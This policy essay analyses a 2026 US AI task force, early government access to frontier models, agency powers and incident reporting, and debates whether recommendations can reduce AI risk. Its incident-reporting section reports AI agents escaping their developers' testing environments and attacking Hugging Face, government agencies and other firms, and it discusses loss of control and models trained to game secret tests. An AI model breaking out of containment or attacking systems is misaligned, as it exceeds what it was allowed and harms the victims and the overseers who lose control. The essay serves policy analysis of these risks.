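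A 2024 pledge was easier to check because it had a deliverable and a deadline. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe AI risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. By the end of 2025, METR had counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies, some of which had missed the deadline. This is a modest result, because a company could keep the promise by posting a document on its website.

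The Accord has no date or published output, so a similar count would be difficult. The working group could fix this without renegotiating the text by asking each signer to name its auditor and give the date of its first audit.

### Early access to models under the June order

The executive order of 2 June 2026 created a different kind of voluntary arrangement, in which companies let the government examine their strongest models early. The order calls these "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify.

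Under the White House order, whether a model qualifies depends on classified tests of how well it can carry out cyber operations. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The arrangement therefore covers only part of the first of the three areas in PCAST's study.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure and want to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

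News accounts often misreported the order's 30-day access period. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that companies would give access at least 30 days before a public release. The order sets a maximum of 30 days, and the period ends when the developer shares the model with other partners, which could be well before the public gets it.

The period was one of the most disputed parts of the order. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to it, called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because laboratories could take part without delaying new models (Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives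 central role to NSA*). The shorter period makes companies more likely to take part, but it also means the government has to finish testing, and the company has to fix any problems it finds, on a schedule built around the company's release date.

A company can refuse to provide access but can't stop the NSA from labeling its model a "covered model". Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order attaches no penalty to the label, but a customer, an insurer or another agency might be more suspicious of a covered model.

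The order gave officials until 1 August to design the arrangement. Three days later, companies were still reviewing a draft in Washington. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

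The government has a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret. Developers could otherwise train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments could learn what the NSA looks for. But the government could disclose which agencies test a model, how many companies have taken part and whether any release changed as a result without revealing the test questions. Without that information, outsiders cannot assess this framework as Wang and her co-authors assessed the 2023 pledge.

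*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but says it builds "significant institutional architecture". Companies were cooperating before the framework was ready. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model later that month. Shortly before both cases, the government had taken a competitor's models off the market.

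### Powers agencies already have

Forlini writes that the export controls the government placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June effectively took the models off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Such controls can restrict access by foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and a company that sells to the public cannot easily check every user's nationality. The controls therefore affected all users and worked much like a temporary licensing requirement.

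This happened in the same month that Trump signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing. The two are consistent on paper, because the disclaimer says only that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes a licence. It does not limit powers under other laws. Export controls can also be imposed quickly, since they are exempt from most notice-and-comment requirements. But they apply to the transfer of a model, so they would not have stopped an American company's test model from attacking another American company.

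The **Federal Trade Commission** can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its power over deception is easier to use. In a case it finalized in February 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without ever testing whether its AI performed like a human one. The commission could apply the same reasoning to a false claim about safety audits. To call a practice unfair, it has to show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. It has used that test against companies with poor data security, and might make a similar argument against a developer with poor containment. It usually cannot use these powers to fine a company for a first offence, but it can impose an order and seek fines if the company breaks it.

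The FTC's leaders also have to want to act. In December 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the AI Action Plan as a reason. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, as Duball points out. Clayton put the FTC back on the list two weeks later.

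The **Justice Department** can prosecute people who commit crimes with AI. The June order directed the attorney general to prioritize cases of computer intrusion, identity fraud and wire fraud that involve AI. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, with wire fraud. They said he had used AI to produce hundreds of thousands of songs and had used automated accounts to play them, earning more than $10 million in royalties.

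The main computer crime law fits escaped models less well, because prosecutors generally have to show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. If an engineer gave an agent a harmless test and the agent attacked a stranger's server, it would be hard to identify anyone who intended the access. The department can also use its lawyers to defend AI companies from regulation. It joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

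**Government purchasing** can influence any company that wants federal customers. TechTarget suggests that taking part in the June framework may become an unofficial requirement for businesses with government contracts. Agencies could make it official by requiring incident reporting or outside audits in their contracts. But they can also use this leverage for other purposes. In February 2026 Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its limits on their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the government in court, and other companies would probably consider the dispute when deciding how much safety to promise.

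The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. One section allows the government to demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, which is especially relevant to a task force with no subpoena power of its own. Biden used the act in Executive Order 14110 to make developers report safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

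Congress wrote the act mainly to secure supplies, so a company could challenge this use of it by arguing that safety tests have little to do with industrial capacity. The section on information also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. While that section is in force, though, Trump could use it to demand the incident logs that the task force otherwise has to request. That would revive a Biden policy his administration chose to end, which is more a political obstacle than a legal one.

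### Reporting incidents

The 2026 escapes of test models show how these pledges and powers might work together. In July, OpenAI confirmed that an agent had broken out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then confirmed three intrusions by its own models. Google made a similar admission, and AFP reports that the companies' programs hacked government agencies as well as other firms.

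The June framework lets the government examine a model shortly before release. It was not designed for escapes like these, which happened during the developers' own tests, possibly before officials had access to the models.

Constantin reports that some of the late disclosures came only after independent researchers had found the incidents. Until an incident is disclosed, the victim may not know to look for damage, and another laboratory may be running tests with the same flaw. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. A system that collected only reports of completed attacks would have missed those warnings.

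California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a company could argue that a hack in which nobody was hurt falls outside the definition.

The task force's October warning against "delayed notification" was stronger in tone, but the passage Stan quotes doesn't give a number of days, so a company cannot tell from it whether two weeks is late. The national standards that Emil Michael's committee is developing are supposed to supply that detail.

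A useful standard would specify what counts as an incident, who receives the report and when the time limit starts. Starting it when the company discovers the incident rewards companies that do not look very hard, even though it seems fair. Since outsiders found some of the summer's escapes first, the standard should also cover how long developers keep records of what their agents did and how often someone checks those records. It should include near misses too, perhaps in a monthly summary instead of an urgent report.

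Companies also have to believe that reporting will not make their position much worse. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face attack, and the plaintiffs argue that the agent's autonomy is no defence. A lawyer advising the next company in that situation would want to know whether a report to Michael could be used as evidence.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical information about a threat, and from regulators who might use that information against them. If a laboratory shared the method its AI agent used to get into a system, the act would protect it from lawsuits over the sharing but not over the intrusion.

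Even that protection is temporary. The act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it about six weeks later in a spending bill. After further extensions, it is due to expire again in December 2026. A company's lawyers may hesitate to approve a reporting system whose legal basis could lapse again.

Banks and utilities have a more durable option in a 2002 law that does not expire. It keeps information about critical infrastructure confidential if companies submit it voluntarily to the Department of Homeland Security, and generally prevents others from using the submission directly in a civil case. The law would help only if the reports went to that department.

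Aviation provides a model for the rest. In the mid-1970s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed that NASA, which cannot punish pilots, would collect confidential reports of unsafe events. The FAA does not use these reports for enforcement, except for accidents and crimes, and it waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot reported within ten days. The two agencies set this up by agreement, without a new law.

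The task force is arranged less favourably, because Michael would collect the reports while Ferguson, whose commission could investigate the companies that send them, is also a vice chair. They could separate collection from investigation in writing before the first report arrives. The Justice Department and the FTC could also publish a leniency policy for companies that report promptly and fix the problem. The policy would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and a later administration could withdraw it.

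| Part of a reporting system | Who can provide it | Does it need Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| A standard and a place to send reports | Michael's committee and the agencies | No |
| A promise to use them | The companies, perhaps through the Accord | No |
| A duty on federal suppliers | Agencies, through their contracts | No |
| A demand for records of past incidents | The FTC, or the president under the Defense Production Act | No, while the act's information section is in force |
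| Leniency from federal enforcers | The Justice Department and the FTC | No |
| Renewal of the 2015 act | Congress | Yes |
| Protection from private lawsuits over an incident | Congress | Yes |
| A general federal duty to report, with fines | Congress | Almost certainly |

The FTC could begin on the fourth row soon. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots, under a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Because the order went to fewer than ten companies, it didn't trigger the Paperwork Reduction Act's long clearance process. An order about escaped models could avoid that process too if it went to the six signers of the Accord plus Microsoft and Amazon, eight companies in all. The companies would have to answer, though their answers might not arrive before February.

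## The argument that recommendations alone cannot reduce AI risk

Federal agencies could do a good deal about AI risk under current law, but the task force can only recommend that they do it. A sceptic could conclude that its report will not make anyone safer, and might argue as follows:

1. The gravest risks from AI come from what a few companies build and release.
2. Competition stops each company from accepting costly limits alone.
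3. A recommendation compels no one.
4. The people who could compel the companies will not act on the recommendations in time.
5. So the review does not reduce the risk.

### Whether a few companies create the gravest risks

Only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models, and the escapes of summer 2026 began in the companies' own tests. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, made a similar point about Anthropic's Mythos model. His organization believes Mythos could have wreaked havoc on the internet and the economy, and that only Anthropic's decision not to release it broadly prevented this (Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*).

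Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on the developers. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to prepare for misuse. They call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks and failures, the most neglected defence. Companies that use AI but don't develop it also create risks. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it.

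If much of the risk depends on how well hospitals, banks and power companies protect their systems, advice can reduce it without compelling anyone. A power company that learns how attackers are getting into similar networks has its own reasons to secure its own. It will probably still spend too little on security, because a blackout costs its customers far more than it costs the company.

Resilience helps less when a developer loses control of a model, since the developer may be the only one able to stop it early. It also helps less against an engineered virus, which could spread before hospitals knew what they were treating. Developers also decide whether to publish a model's weights, which affects how widely available it is. The sceptic's claim is therefore strong for loss of control, fairly strong for biology, and only partly right for cyberattacks.

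### Anthropic's delay and the pressure of competition

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company had unilaterally delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

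The delay probably slowed Anthropic by much less than six weeks, because its researchers kept working. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days for the resulting delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks the group's model slightly understates that delay.

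Outsiders also cannot tell what Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages of training. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors showed no sign of punishing the company for its caution, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks.

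Amodei's proposed "speed limit" is better evidence about competition. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long as he will accept for Anthropic alone.

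*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such waits would delay superintelligence. Lifland gives estimates for two earlier milestones.

| Wait after each new model | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
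| 60 days, or 60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimates | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The delays accumulate because researchers get each new model late, which delays the next one too. They stay fairly small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

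In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now writes that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 km/h.

A company that takes the danger seriously can still have a reason not to stop development unless its rivals do too. Suppose its leaders think there is an 80% chance of a good outcome if they build the most powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By their own estimates, dropping out would make the world less safe. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post attributes roughly this reasoning to Amodei. But every company can reason this way about its rivals, even though they cannot all be the safest.

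The companies could try to slow down together. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the idea within a day of Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. Parekh describes the companies as asking the government to enforce the slowdown for everyone, which suggests that they do not trust one another to keep to it.

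OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has changed his position on federal control before. In May 2023 he asked senators for an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". His support for pacing may not last either, so a legislator who wants to use it should probably act soon.

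The task force could help the companies cooperate without compelling them. Competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, but the Justice Department and the FTC can tell them in advance whether the agencies would object to a particular agreement. The task force could recommend that the agencies do this for an agreement on a common waiting period. That would help only companies that already want to wait, and it would not affect Chinese developers. When the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked JD Vance in May 2025 whether the United States should pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

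### Whether advice from powerful officials is only advice

Recommendations are not binding, but companies may follow them anyway if they fear what the government will do otherwise. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in spring 2026 that leading laboratories were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps". In June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, by Parekh's count. After that, companies will read a suggestion from Andrew Ferguson or Emil Michael more carefully than the same suggestion from a university.

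The sceptic can reply that the companies are then responding to the threat, which predates the report and does not depend on its recommendations. The threat also weakens when officials seem reluctant to use it, as Clayton does when he promises to prevent overregulation. But the report could make the threat more specific, for example by setting a deadline for reporting escapes and saying that the administration will seek a law if companies miss it.

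### Whether anyone will act in time

The sceptic's fourth claim is a forecast, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is right. The administration's statements support it. Trump wants the United States to lead in AI, which he considers bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, according to The News International. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future would be won "by building", not "by hand-wringing about safety".

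Even officials who want to act may be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

How much time lawmakers have is in dispute. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is, roughly, an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the best human researchers. On that forecast, a law passed in 2028 would come after one of the most important changes it was meant to govern.

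Kapoor and colleagues also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In the researchers' first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and the results could change quickly. They also think how fast AI changes society will depend more on people and organizations than on capabilities. If so, Congress has more time than Lifland and his colleagues think, at least for harms that depend on wide use.

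The November 2026 elections are the best reason to think Congress might act. Democrats won both chambers and are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The new Congress takes office on 3 January, four to six weeks before the task force's report is due.

Some members of Congress want much more than testing. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are promoting with Senator Bernie Sanders. Companies would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI, and the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison. The bill lapses when the old Congress ends, so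 its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Senate negotiators also made a more moderate proposal before the election. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which Democrats do not have. Congress would also have to decide what happens to state laws. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, which conflicts with the September draft. A broad federal safety law in 2027 therefore looks unlikely, though a narrow one is possible.

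People who disagree about much else support putting outside examiners in AI companies. Senator Mark Kelly wants "independent examiners in these companies, now", as Mills (2026) reports in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Amodei proposes a law that would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, and Lifland, who wants a pause that Amodei rejects, supports the proposal. If the task force also recommended such a law, Republicans would find it easier to vote for.

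The president can act on AI without waiting for Congress. Axios notes that fifteen months after Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI, his White House was preparing to vet new models because the model Mythos had alarmed officials. The order on early access followed in June. The government can evidently act within months, even when its leaders dislike regulation. But it was reacting to a model's abilities, not to a report, so this is little evidence that anyone will follow the task force's advice.

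### From "probably not" to "not at all"

The sceptic's conclusion is too strong even if the four claims are mostly right. A report that officials will probably ignore will probably have no effect on the gravest risks, but a small chance of a large effect still has value.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that officials take a strong measure in time, a 25% chance that they would not have taken it without the report, and that the measure removes a tenth of the risk. The expected reduction is

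0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.005

or half a percent of the risk. These numbers are invented, and the true figure could be far lower. For a risk that could kill millions of people, half a percent would easily justify a few months of officials' time. It would not justify treating the review as the government's main response.

### Does the review postpone action?

A review could increase the risk if officials use it as a reason to wait. Senator Brian Schatz came closest to this argument in November, after Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be safely released. He called it "absolutely indefensible" to say "we will take this up next year" when the risks were imminent. He was criticizing delay in general, not the task force, but the same criticism could apply to waiting for its report, which is due in February.

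Waiting matters more the sooner the danger arrives. If companies fully automated AI research on 1 July 2027, for example, the review would take up 120 of the 259 days between the adoption of the task force's charter and that date. If full automation took ten years, those 120 days would hardly matter.

However, a review delays action only if somebody would otherwise have acted. Trump opposed federal legislation on AI before the report was due, so he did not need the review as an excuse to oppose it. The task force has also been working on incident reporting in the meantime. Not all critics of voluntary measures object to official groups. When the White House was considering a working group on AI in May 2026, Aguirre called the premise "enormously encouraging" and asked that the group produce "concrete, enforceable measures".

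So far, the case that the review is delaying anything is weak. It would be stronger if the White House told Congress in January to hold its bills until the report came out, or if the report recommended another study of a measure that several parties already support. Congress can avoid most of any delay by holding hearings and drafting bills before February.

### Would rules written in 120 days be worse than none?

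People who worry about haste argue that if nobody can measure the danger well, a rule may stop useful work and miss the real threat. Clayton and Scott Kupor make versions of this argument from within the task force, with Clayton warning about overregulation and Kupor about a "static set of knowledge." From outside the government, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (Christoph, 2026) describes the challenge as reining in AI without "kneecapping" the American advantage.

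Some people who want strong rules accept part of the argument. Amodei thinks the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland replies that contested judgement calls are unavoidable because people know so little about how to measure these risks. He would still give the government this power because he trusts the companies even less to weigh their profits against public safety.

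They also disagree about which rule to write, and a 120-day task force is not going to settle that. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability levels unless their safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. His method avoids judging each model, but the cap would also stop harmless research if set too low and would do nothing if set too high.

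A hurried federal law could be worse than none if it overrode stronger state laws. If Congress passed a weak reporting requirement that also cancelled California's SB 53, developers would have fewer obligations than before, and the states could not fix the mistake. For this reason, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants states to stay free to regulate frontier AI, and would let federal law override state law only on narrow points that federal law already covers.

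But some rules require much less knowledge. Requiring records of what AI agents do, reports of escapes and access for outside examiners would help officials learn how dangerous the models are. If Congress set a bad reporting deadline, it could change it later. It could also make the whole law expire after two years to limit the damage from a mistake. Haste is therefore a good argument against prison terms and permanent capability limits, but a poor one against reporting and inspection.

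### The same report in three situations

Suppose the task force publishes a report in February recommending that hospitals install security updates within a week, that federal agencies share their test results on frontier models, and that Congress require outside examiners at the companies that build those models.

Even a good report, if nobody else reads it, could influence only the officials who wrote it, who might run their own agencies a little differently.

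A president who is willing to act can order agencies to share test results the morning after the report arrives, and can offer hospitals money if Congress has already provided it. He would need a law to impose a general duty to admit examiners, though he could ask Congress for one. Because he is already willing to act, the report would mainly influence what he chooses to do.

Suppose the report comes out a week after an AI agent shuts down computer systems at dozens of hospitals and patients die. Members of Congress would want to pass something quickly, but most would not have a bill ready. If the report included a usable draft bill, the proposal for outside examiners could become law within weeks. A disaster can even revive interest in a report that everyone ignored, as the attacks of September 2001 did for the Hart-Rudman Commission's warning.

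An accident would also distort legislators' choice of recommendations. After a hospital attack, they would probably favour the recommendation about hospital updates, even if the report gave strong reasons to worry more about engineered viruses. They might also pass a poor proposal simply because it was ready.

The report's wording is identical in all three cases, so its effect depends on who reads it and what they are willing to do. Once there are readers willing to act, the wording matters too. If the report called for "continued vigilance" instead of making its three recommendations, nothing would change in the first case, but after the accident Congress would have to work from whatever drafts companies and campaigners had ready. The task force cannot know in February which situation it will face, but it can write recommendations that someone could use in a hurry.
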